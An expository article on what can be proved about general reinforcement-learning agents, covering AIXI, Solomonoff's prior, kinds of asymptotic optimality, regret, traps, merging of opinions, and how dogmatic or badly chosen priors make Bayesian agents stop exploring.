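# What can be proved about artificial general intelligence: properties, agent models and the limits of proof

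## What does a guarantee about a general agent say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn any task a person can learn, rather than one built only for chess or speech recognition. Since about 2000, a small group of theorists has treated such machines as mathematical objects. They write an agent as an algorithm, define the set of worlds it might face, and try to prove how it will behave in them. They want to know which good properties they can prove, and for which agents. Kumagai (2021) asked much the same question in *Theoretical consideration of AGI models*, a report to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence: which kinds of models and algorithms can be theoretically guaranteed to have the properties people want from an AGI?

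Theorists want proofs because a general agent will meet situations that nobody tested in advance. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal for AI that carries machine-checkable proofs, makes the usual point that tests can show that problems are present but not that they are absent. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of general agents, describes a harder problem. An agent that loses a video game can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot, so it must avoid the cliff without any example of falling. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those nobody has tried, but gives no assurance outside them. Most of the effort in reading such a theorem therefore goes into examining its assumptions.

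### The agent, the environment and value

The theory uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor commands and data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

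The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. An *environment* $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. The policy and the environment interact only through actions, observations and rewards. Leike calls this a dualistic model and concedes that it fits a chess program better than a robot, because the robot's computer is part of the world the robot acts on.

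An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so theorists weight the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k$ and choose the discounts so that their total is finite. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the total weight from step $t$ onwards. The *value* of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

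$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the average over the futures that the policy and the environment can produce together from that history. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so the value at step ten can be compared with the value at step ten million. $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value any policy can reach from the same history.

Discounting also determines how far ahead an agent plans. The *effective horizon* is the number of future steps that carry all but a small share of the remaining weight. With the common geometric discount $\gamma_t = 0.99^t$, the next 459 steps carry 99 percent of the weight, whatever the agent's age. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$, the horizon grows as the agent ages, and at step 1,000 the same 99 percent is spread over about 99,000 further steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) found in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the choice of discount can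 determine whether an agent with a given guarantee exists.

If the designer knows the environment, the theory is nearly complete. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the best agent for a known environment as the one that maximises expected total reward. If the agent's lifetime is finite and the environment is deterministic, a computer could find this agent by checking every possible behaviour. Hutter considers this unremarkable, because assuming the environment is known removes the difficulty. A general agent does not know its environment, and a policy that is excellent in one environment may be terrible in another. A guarantee about a general agent therefore has to specify the environments in which it holds.

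### The form of a guarantee

Positive theorems about general agents share one form:

> For every environment $\mu$ in the class $M$, agent $A$ has property $P$, in the sense $S$, under assumption $C$.

$A$ is an *agent model*, a formally defined algorithm or decision rule. $M$ is the *environment class*, the set of possible worlds over which the guarantee holds. $P$ is the desired property, such as acting optimally. $S$ specifies whether the agent has that property always, eventually, on average, or with high probability. $C$ contains the remaining conditions, typically on the discount function and the agent's prior beliefs. The most common is *realizability*, the condition that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and starts with a probability above zero.

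One of Leike's theorems illustrates these parts. The agent is Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The class is any countable set of environments, the property is optimal action, the sense is "in the limit, in expectation", and the assumption is realizability. If the sense were omitted, the theorem would seem to guarantee optimal action from the first day.

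*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model corresponds to $M$ and the specification to $P$. The verifier has no counterpart in the older theory, where a mathematician proves a theorem about an algorithm once and nobody has to certify a particular machine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of safety by design among its research directions, including guarantees that cover only some modules of a system.

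### Three kinds of long-run optimality, and regret

The sense $S$ causes the most misreadings. For the property "acts optimally", the guarantee concerns the gap $D_t = V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$, the difference between the best value achievable from the history $h_{<t}$ and the value the agent's policy achieves from there. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if this gap vanishes in the long run, but definitions differ in what "vanishes" means.

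| Asymptotic optimality | Condition, for every environment in the class |
|---|---|
| strong | $D_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| in mean | the expected value of $D_t$ tends to 0 |
| weak | the time average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1 |

Strong optimality implies both of the others, while Leike notes that neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. *Regret* is a different measure. It ignores discounting and counts the expected reward lost over the first $m$ steps, compared with the best policy for the true environment:

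$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

Theorists count regret as low, or *sublinear*, when it grows more slowly than $m$, so that the average loss per step shrinks to nothing.

Two slot machines are enough to distinguish these notions. Machine A pays 1 with probability 2/3 and machine B pays 1 with probability 1/3, but the agent does not know which is which. Each pull of B earns 1/3 less on average than a pull of A. An agent that picks at random forever therefore earns $m/6$ less on average over $m$ pulls than one that always picks A. Its regret is linear, and it fails every standard in the table.

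Strong optimality requires the probability of pulling B next to tend to zero in almost every run, so an agent that uses no randomness must eventually stop pulling B. Weak optimality lets it return to B forever, as long as B's share of the pulls tends to zero. Optimality in mean allows occasional bad streaks. Suppose an agent normally pulls A, but at step $t$ begins a streak of ten pulls of B with probability $1/t$. These streaks never stop occurring, and the gap is not small during one, so strong optimality fails. The expected gap still tends to zero because the streaks become ever rarer.

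Low regret limits the total number of pulls of B. Suppose an agent pulls B only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In a million steps it pulls B 20 times and loses fewer than seven of the roughly 667,000 units attainable. Its regret grows only logarithmically with time, which is about as slow as one could ask for. But the agent is not strongly optimal, because with the discount of 0.99 the gap is at least 1/300 at each of those steps, and there are infinitely many of them. Leike uses a bandit with the same schedule of bad pulls to show that low regret does not imply strong optimality.

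The limit notions can also count an agent as optimal despite large early losses. An agent that pulls B a million times and A ever after is optimal in all three senses, although it loses about 333,000 units. Its regret is also sublinear, since it stops growing. Only a numerical bound that holds from the first step would rule this agent out. *AIXIjs* (2017), an introduction to general agents built around a software demonstration, explains that the theory mostly relies on limits because the time an agent needs to learn depends on the environment, so no fixed deadline suits every environment.

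### Traps

A mistake on a slot machine does not reduce the reward an agent can get later. Many environments, however, contain *traps*, which are situations that the agent cannot leave and that lower all the reward it can get from then on. In an online guide, Aslanides calls traps central to many of the field's negative results, since an agent that does not know beforehand which actions lead into them can hardly learn safely by trial and error.

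The simplest example, which Leike takes from Hutter, has two environments. In one, the left door leads to reward 1 forever ("heaven") and the right door to reward 0 forever ("hell"). In the other, the doors are swapped. The agent chooses once, without knowing which environment it is in. If it always picks the left door, its regret after $m$ steps is zero in the first environment and $m$ in the second. If it always picks the right door, the reverse is true. No agent can have sublinear regret over a class that contains both environments.

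Asymptotic optimality, unlike regret, compares the agent with the best that is still possible rather than the best that was possible at the start. Once the agent is in hell, every policy earns zero, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point this out about their own definitions and call it a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that do not allow recovery. A theorem that an agent "becomes optimal" can therefore hold even if the agent lost all future reward on the first day.

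### From slot machines to all computable worlds

The environment class matters as much as the sense. The smallest class in common use contains only *bandits*, which are problems like the slot machines. In a bandit, there is nothing to observe, and the reward depends only on the latest action. A finite *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state, and that state and the action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. Most Atari video games fit this description if one counts the last four screens as a single observation.

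In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent gets only clues to the state, so it needs a memory. Leike gives the example of a supermarket shopper who cannot see what is missing at home. The most general class contains all *computable* environments, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could work out. Leike considers computability a mild restriction, arguing that current physics is computable and that a finite volume with finite energy holds only a finite amount of information.

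For a fixed agent, a guarantee over a large class of environments also holds for every smaller class inside it, so theorists want the class to be as large as possible. But the agent may fail in any environment they add. They have proved explicit regret bounds for finite MDPs without traps. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal under any computable discount. A larger class usually permits only weaker guarantees, but not always, because the environment class often doubles as the agent's set of hypotheses. Adding hypotheses changes the agent, which may then behave differently even in the original, easier environments.

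### AIXI

The best-known agent model takes the whole top class as its hypotheses. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it in one line. At step $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

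The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the world that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The innermost sum runs over all the programs that reproduce what the agent has seen so far and continue with a particular future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much. Simple explanations therefore start with a large advantage, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight. The bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The outer sums average over what the environment may do, and the maxima that alternate with them select the best action at each remaining step, in chronological order.

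AIXI maximises expected reward under a *Bayesian mixture* of all computable environments, which is an average of them weighted by prior probability and updated on experience. This version uses a fixed lifetime instead of a discount function. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, and Leike advises treating AIXI as an abstract description of a very capable learner, not as a plan for building one.

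### Starting from the property

Optimal reward is only one candidate for $P$. Theorists have also asked whether a general agent will come to predict its environment correctly, how fast it will learn, whether it can avoid traps while learning, whether it will avoid tampering with the source of its reward, and whether it will let people correct it or switch it off. Some of these properties are hard to state formally, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to humans that a proof could use. *Provably safe systems* argues that proof is still very useful for properties that are easy to specify, many of them in cybersecurity.

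To match agents with properties, one can start with an algorithm and ask what is true of it, or start with a property and ask which agents, if any, have it. Hutter started with the formula for AIXI, and about nine years later he still wrote that a convincing notion of optimality for it was lacking. Kumagai's question starts with the property, as does the work of Lattimore and Hutter, who defined strong and weak optimality before they had an agent that met either definition. Starting with the property makes it possible to discover that no agent has it. Hutter had once conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal for all computable environments, and Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, but this left open whether some better agent might do everything one could want. By starting from the definition, Lattimore and Hutter could show that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal.

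## Is a general agent guaranteed to learn to predict its environment?

To choose well among actions, an agent needs to predict their results. If the true environment is among a Bayesian agent's hypotheses, its predictions about the results of its own behaviour provably converge to the true probabilities, even in environments with traps. The theorem does not guarantee accurate predictions about actions the agent never takes.

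The proof is easiest to follow when the agent takes no actions and only predicts. A predictor receives a sequence of symbols $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ drawn from an unknown distribution $\mu$. Before each symbol arrives, the predictor assigns a probability to every possible value.

No agent can learn to predict its environment well without some initial preference among hypotheses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess the output for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and each possible output for 0 occurs in exactly one in 19 of them. A learner that weights all functions equally has therefore learned nothing about the inputs it has not seen. Success on earlier problems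 cannot justify a preference either, because the same counting argument applies to a series of problems.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a preference for short programs. Suppose that someone feeds fair coin flips into a universal computer $U$ as its program. Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

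$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A particular 100-bit program has probability $2^{-100}$. The sum counts each program once and ignores longer inputs that extend it. The formula for AIXI contains the same sum, with the agent's actions as an extra input.

$M$ is also a Bayesian mixture. Leike explains that averaging every distribution that a program can approximate from below, each weighted by about $2^{-K}$, gives an equivalent prior. Here $K$ is the distribution's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Like AIXI, $M$ is an ideal that no computer can evaluate exactly.

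### The bound on total error

The guarantee for $M$ follows from a fact about all Bayesian mixtures. Write the mixture as $\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, where $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and suppose that the truth $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every sequence } x_{1:n}.$$

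This property is called *dominance*. Dividing and taking logarithms gives $\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$. The inequality holds for every sequence that $\mu$ can produce, so it also holds on average over sequences drawn from $\mu$. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

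The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so $D_n$ equals the expected total of $n$ one-step divergences. At each step, the squared differences between the true and the forecast probabilities add up to no more than the one-step divergence. Since $n$ was arbitrary,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_a \bigl(\mu(a\mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

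For a hypothesis 100 bits long, $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$, so the expected total over an infinite future is at most $100\ln 2$, or about 69. If the symbols are bits, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total. On average, the predictor is therefore off by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 steps, however long it runs. Solomonoff published a bound of this kind in 1978. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states it for binary sequences with half the constant, because he counts the error on only one of the two possible symbols.

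Suppose that the sequence is deterministic and that the predictor always guesses the symbol to which the mixture gives the highest probability. When a guess is wrong, the mixture gave the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole true sequence falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never falls below $2^{-100}$, so the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

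In a random world even a predictor that knows $\mu$ keeps making mistakes, so we count how many more the mixture makes. Leike proves that if the true probability of each bit always differs from one half by at least $\varepsilon$, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most $D_n/\varepsilon$. Suppose that at every step one of the two bits has a 90 percent chance. The predictor that knows $\mu$ is then wrong on a tenth of all steps on average, and the mixture makes at most 173 more mistakes on average, however long it runs.

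These figures are averages, so the error in a particular run can be larger. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives bounds on the total error that hold with high probability. It also gives an example with only two hypotheses in which unlucky data push the total error well above its average.

The theorem also doesn't determine when the errors will occur. A sequence of a million zeros followed by only ones has a short program, but just before the switch the predictor will give another zero a probability close to 1. For a deterministic sequence, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the probability given to the correct next symbol falls short of 1 by less than $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. The shortfall can be much larger at the remaining steps, because the mixture has to keep some weight on a change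 at any step whose number has a short description, such as step one million. No computable function of $t$ that tends to zero bounds the shortfall at every step from some point on.

### Predictors that only approximate the mixture

Any predictor we can build will at best approximate the mixture $M$. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) proved that if a predictor's KL divergence from $M$ is at most $\eta$ bits, its total squared error in an environment of weight $w$ is at most about $\log_2(1/w) + \eta/w$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the second term is about 1 for an environment of weight $2^{-10}$, which is small next to the first term of 10, but it exceeds $10^{27}$ for an environment of weight $2^{-100}$.

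A better proof could not remove the second term. Suppose a predictor copies the mixture everywhere except after one opening sequence, to which the mixture assigns an extremely low probability. After that opening, it predicts "fifty-fifty" for a very long time. This flaw adds almost no error when averaged over the mixture, but in a deterministic environment that always starts with this opening, the predictor is wrong throughout the long stretch. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many environments, some predictor within the tolerance does roughly as badly as the bound allows.

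If the environments are instead drawn at random from the prior, the average extra error is only of order $\eta$. A learned predictor can therefore score very well on average and still have no useful guarantee in a particular complicated environment. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models do well on benchmarks and poorly on rare tasks.

### From the next symbol to the whole future

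An agent needs more than good forecasts of the next symbol, since the value of a policy depends on everything that will happen later. The result that covers the whole future is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the learner's beliefs, and suppose that $Q$ gives a positive probability to every event that has a positive probability under $P$. This condition is called *absolute continuity*. Then, with $P$-probability 1,

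$$\sup_A \bigl|P(A\mid x_{<t}) - Q(A\mid x_{<t})\bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $A$ ranges over all events, including events about the infinite future, and the largest disagreement over any event is called the *total variation distance*. The theorem is known as *merging of opinions*. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents it as a result about two people who start with different beliefs and watch the same data. If neither rules out anything the other considers possible, both are certain that their forecasts will converge.

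A Bayesian mixture that includes the truth meets the condition, because dominance gives $Q(A) \ge w_\mu P(A)$ for every event $A$. Leike illustrates the strength of the conclusion with the puzzle of the black ravens. Nobody can inspect infinitely many ravens, but if all ravens are black, the mixture's probability for "all ravens are black" tends to 1. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so it provides no figure like 69 for beliefs about the distant future.

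### The value of the agent's own policy

Now suppose the agent also acts, following a fixed policy $\pi$. The policy and the true environment determine a distribution $\mu^\pi$ over histories, and the policy and the mixture determine another, $\xi^\pi$. The policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both, so dominance still holds: $\xi^\pi \ge w_\mu\,\mu^\pi$. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that the agent's beliefs about its own future history merge with the true distribution.

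A policy's value is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, and the averages of any such quantity under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between them. Hence

$$\bigl|V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr| \le \sup_A\bigl|\xi^\pi(A\mid h_{<t}) - \mu^\pi(A\mid h_{<t})\bigr| \to 0$$

with probability 1 when the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$. This is *on-policy value convergence*. Leike proves it for every policy and every countable environment class that contains the truth. An agent that has walked through the wrong door into hell will learn, correctly, that it can expect no more reward.

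Some learners' predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but never for the whole future. Leike shows that these learners' value estimates still converge if the effective horizon is bounded, because rewards beyond the horizon hardly count.

### A door the agent never opens

An agent can achieve on-policy convergence without finding a good policy. For example, an agent might be in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and has one closed door. The agent assigns probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that the space behind the door gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that it gives nothing forever. If the agent goes through the door, it cannot come back. It values staying at 0.5 and opening the door at 0.1, so it stays.

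Both hypotheses make the same predictions for an agent that stays in the room. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factor at every step, and after a million steps the probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.9. If the good hypothesis is true, the agent forfeits half of the attainable reward for ever, although it never makes a wrong prediction. Its estimate of the value of staying is correct, as the theorem requires, but its estimate for opening the door is 0.1 when the true value is 1, and nothing it observes in the room can correct this.

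In the theorem's notation, $V^\pi_\xi$ approaches $V^\pi_\mu$, but $V^\pi_\mu$ may stay far below $V^*_\mu$. Histories in which the door opens have probability zero under the agent's policy, so merging doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs about them. *Off-policy* knowledge is knowledge of what would happen under other policies, and an agent can be sure of getting it only by trying the relevant actions. Leike observes that an agent that explores enough makes every action on-policy. In this room, though, if the bad hypothesis were true, the agent would lose everything in a single experiment.

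### The choice of universal machine

Solomonoff's prior depends on the universal computer $U$, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest description of any hypothesis by at most the interpreter's length, $c$ bits. The hypothesis's prior weight falls by a factor of at most about $2^c$, and the bound on total squared error rises by at most about $c\ln 2$. For a 1,000-bit interpreter, that increase is about 693 in total over an infinite future.

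How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the two complexities can differ by any amount if the machines are chosen after the sequence. A designer could build a universal machine on which the 100-bit hypothesis takes one bit, or a million. The figure of 69 therefore depends on both the hypothesis and the machine. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the method's success, since the proof uses only dominance, which any mixture with positive weights has. He is right about the convergence theorem, but the preference for short programs determines which worlds get small error bounds. Some worlds must get large ones because the weights cannot add up to more than 1.

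Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the constants can be large and propose giving the machine access to all the information its designer has, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove that another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, but the prior now depends on what the particular designer knows.

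A bad choice of universal machine does limited damage to a predictor, because the predictor's beliefs don't affect the data it receives, and those data gradually correct the weights. An acting agent's beliefs influence which data it gets. In the example of the room with the door, if the good hypothesis starts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, the agent values opening the door at 0.6, goes through at once and earns 1 at every step. Lowering the true hypothesis's weight from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the bound on a predictor's total squared error by less than 2, but it halves the agent's reward at every step forever. A change of universal machine can shift the weights by far more than a factor of six, and Leike uses such shifts to construct versions of AIXI that behave very badly.

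## Is an ideal Bayesian agent guaranteed to act optimally?

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI is guaranteed to choose the policy with the highest expected reward under its own prior. But the agent may still act suboptimally in the environment it faces, even after unlimited experience and even if that environment is among its hypotheses. In a 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and several theorems he had proved seemed to support this.

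### What Hutter proved

Before any experience, the value of a policy $\pi$ under a Bayesian mixture $\xi$ is a weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$. The *Bayes-optimal* policy $\pi_\xi$ maximises this sum. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all computable environments.

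A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes a sum of its values across environments, each multiplied by a positive weight. A policy that did at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one would have a larger sum, which contradicts that maximum.

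Pareto optimality still leaves room for a rival that loses a little in one environment and gains a lot in many others. Hutter therefore also proved *balanced Pareto optimality*, which says that for every rival $\pi$,

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu - V^{\pi}_\nu\right) \ge 0.$$

A rival agent's gains, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed its weighted losses. If it loses 0.001 in only one environment, it can gain at most 0.00001 in an environment with 100 times that one's prior weight, but up to 0.1 in an environment with a hundredth of the weight. AIXI's prior gives simple environments the most weight, so a rival can gain least there.

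In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same sum to define intelligence. They condensed definitions from many fields into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg-Hutter intelligence* of a policy is its average value over all computable environments, with each environment $\nu$ weighted by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so that simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Leike proves that maximal intelligence, balanced Pareto optimality and Bayes optimality at the start of the agent's life are the same property, so the three results amount to a single argument for AIXI.

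Hutter's *self-optimizing* theorem goes further, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. It says that if some sequence of policies approaches the optimal value in every environment of the class, then the Bayes-optimal policy does so too. The central step is an inequality that holds for any rival $\tilde\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class:

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu \le \frac{1}{w_\mu}\sum_\nu w_\nu\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\right).$$

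The Bayesian agent minimizes the weighted sum of its shortfalls over all environments in the class. Its shortfall in the true environment $\mu$, multiplied by $w_\mu$, is one term of that sum, so it cannot exceed the sum. If a rival comes within 0.001 of the optimum in every environment and $w_\mu$ is 0.1, the Bayesian agent comes within 0.01 of the optimum in $\mu$. For later stages of the agent's life, Hutter replaces the prior weights with the updated ones and shows that the weight of the true environment does not shrink to zero.

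Hutter applied the theorem to *ergodic* MDPs, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. A rival agent can act at random for a while, estimate the transition probabilities and then follow the best policy for its estimates. The argument requires the effective horizon to grow without limit, as it does with the discount $1/t^2$, so that the random phase takes up a vanishing share of it. The argument fails with geometric discounting because the horizon stays fixed.

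Leike calls the theorem a source of "great confusion", because readers can easily mistake which histories it concerns. The theorem guarantees that the Bayesian agent becomes optimal only when rival policies approach the optimal value from the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces. Doing well after their own, more thorough exploration is not enough. In ergodic MDPs, a rival can meet this condition by ignoring the past and exploring afresh. In the class of all computable environments, no sequence of policies meets it, so the theorem does not apply to AIXI. This remains true even if AIXI's true environment is an ergodic MDP, because the theorem requires a mixture that contains only such environments.

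### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy, including one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Proving that a Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal in this class therefore doesn't show that it acts better than any other agent.

Take any policy $\pi$ and a rival that does better in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some history. Consider a world that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and reward 0 forever if it does not. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this world, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere. The world is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action. The world is also a finite POMDP,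 so every policy is Pareto optimal even in that much smaller class.

Balanced Pareto optimality and Legg-Hutter intelligence do distinguish between policies, but how they rank policies depends on the prior, and therefore on the universal machine that determines which programs are short.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main example is a prior that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule. Let $\pi$ be any computable deterministic policy, such as "always press the left button", and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment $H$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent deviates, $H$ gives reward 0 from then on. AIXI's formal class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and $H$ is one of them. The *dogmatic prior* is the mixture

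$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent gives $H$ a probability of $1/1.1$, or about 0.909, and the ordinary mixture about 0.091.

While the agent obeys the rule, $H$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so their weights never change, as with the two hypotheses about the closed door. At each step it compares two options:

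- If it obeys, it expects at least the value that $\pi$ has under the ordinary mixture, because $H$ and $\xi$ agree about what follows.
- If it deviates, it expects nothing with probability 0.909 and at most 1 with probability 0.091, so deviating is worth at most about 0.091.

The agent therefore obeys any computable rule whose expected value under the ordinary mixture stays above 0.1. If that value falls low enough, the agent has little to lose and may break the rule.

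This agent is still an AIXI, because it gives every computable environment a positive weight, updates correctly and maximises expected reward. Every hypothesis keeps at least a twentieth of its ordinary weight, so if the prior were used only for prediction, the bound on total squared error would rise by at most $\ln 20$, or about 3. But an agent that uses the prior to choose actions may never explore.

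The dogmatic agent can do badly even on simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but the rule it follows gets only every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3, less than it would earn by guessing at random. On a row of slot machines, it can stay forever on any machine that sometimes pays. The threat fails if the agent cares only about the next reward, because it then ignores any punishment that starts later.

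The dogmatic prior also undermines the Legg-Hutter intelligence measure. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, some version of AIXI has a starting value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. So if a policy has a very low Legg-Hutter score, some version of AIXI scores almost as low. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can have a similar effect. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on a world in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Under a suitable universal machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

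An *indifference prior* produces a different failure in agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter's universal machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask to scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all masks, every sequence of actions has the same expected result, so all policies are Bayes-optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. The construction looks artificial because the machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and works only for the lifetime it was built for.

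### When exploring stops being worth the cost

Even with a reasonable prior, a Bayesian agent can stop exploring too early. Suppose machine A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and the agent is unsure about machine B. The agent discounts the reward at step $t$ by a factor of $0.9^t$, so the next step carries a tenth of the remaining weight.

| Hypothesis about machine B | Probability at the start | Probability after B fails at step 1 |
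|---|---|---|
| pays 1 at every step | 0.25 | 0 |
| pays nothing up to step 100, then 1 at every step | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| never pays | 0.72 | 0.96 |

If the agent tries B at step 1 and B succeeds, it can get a reward of 1 at every step. If B fails, the agent gets no reward for that step and then returns to A, for a total value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Trying B is therefore worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for staying with A, so the agent tries B.

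Suppose B fails. Until step 100, another attempt would certainly fail too. After step 100, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.04 and is worth $0.04 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.45 = 0.472$, which is less than 0.5. The agent learns nothing about B from A's payments, so this calculation never changes and the agent stays with A forever. If B did start paying after step 100, the agent earns half of what it could from then on, even though it has made no error of reasoning.

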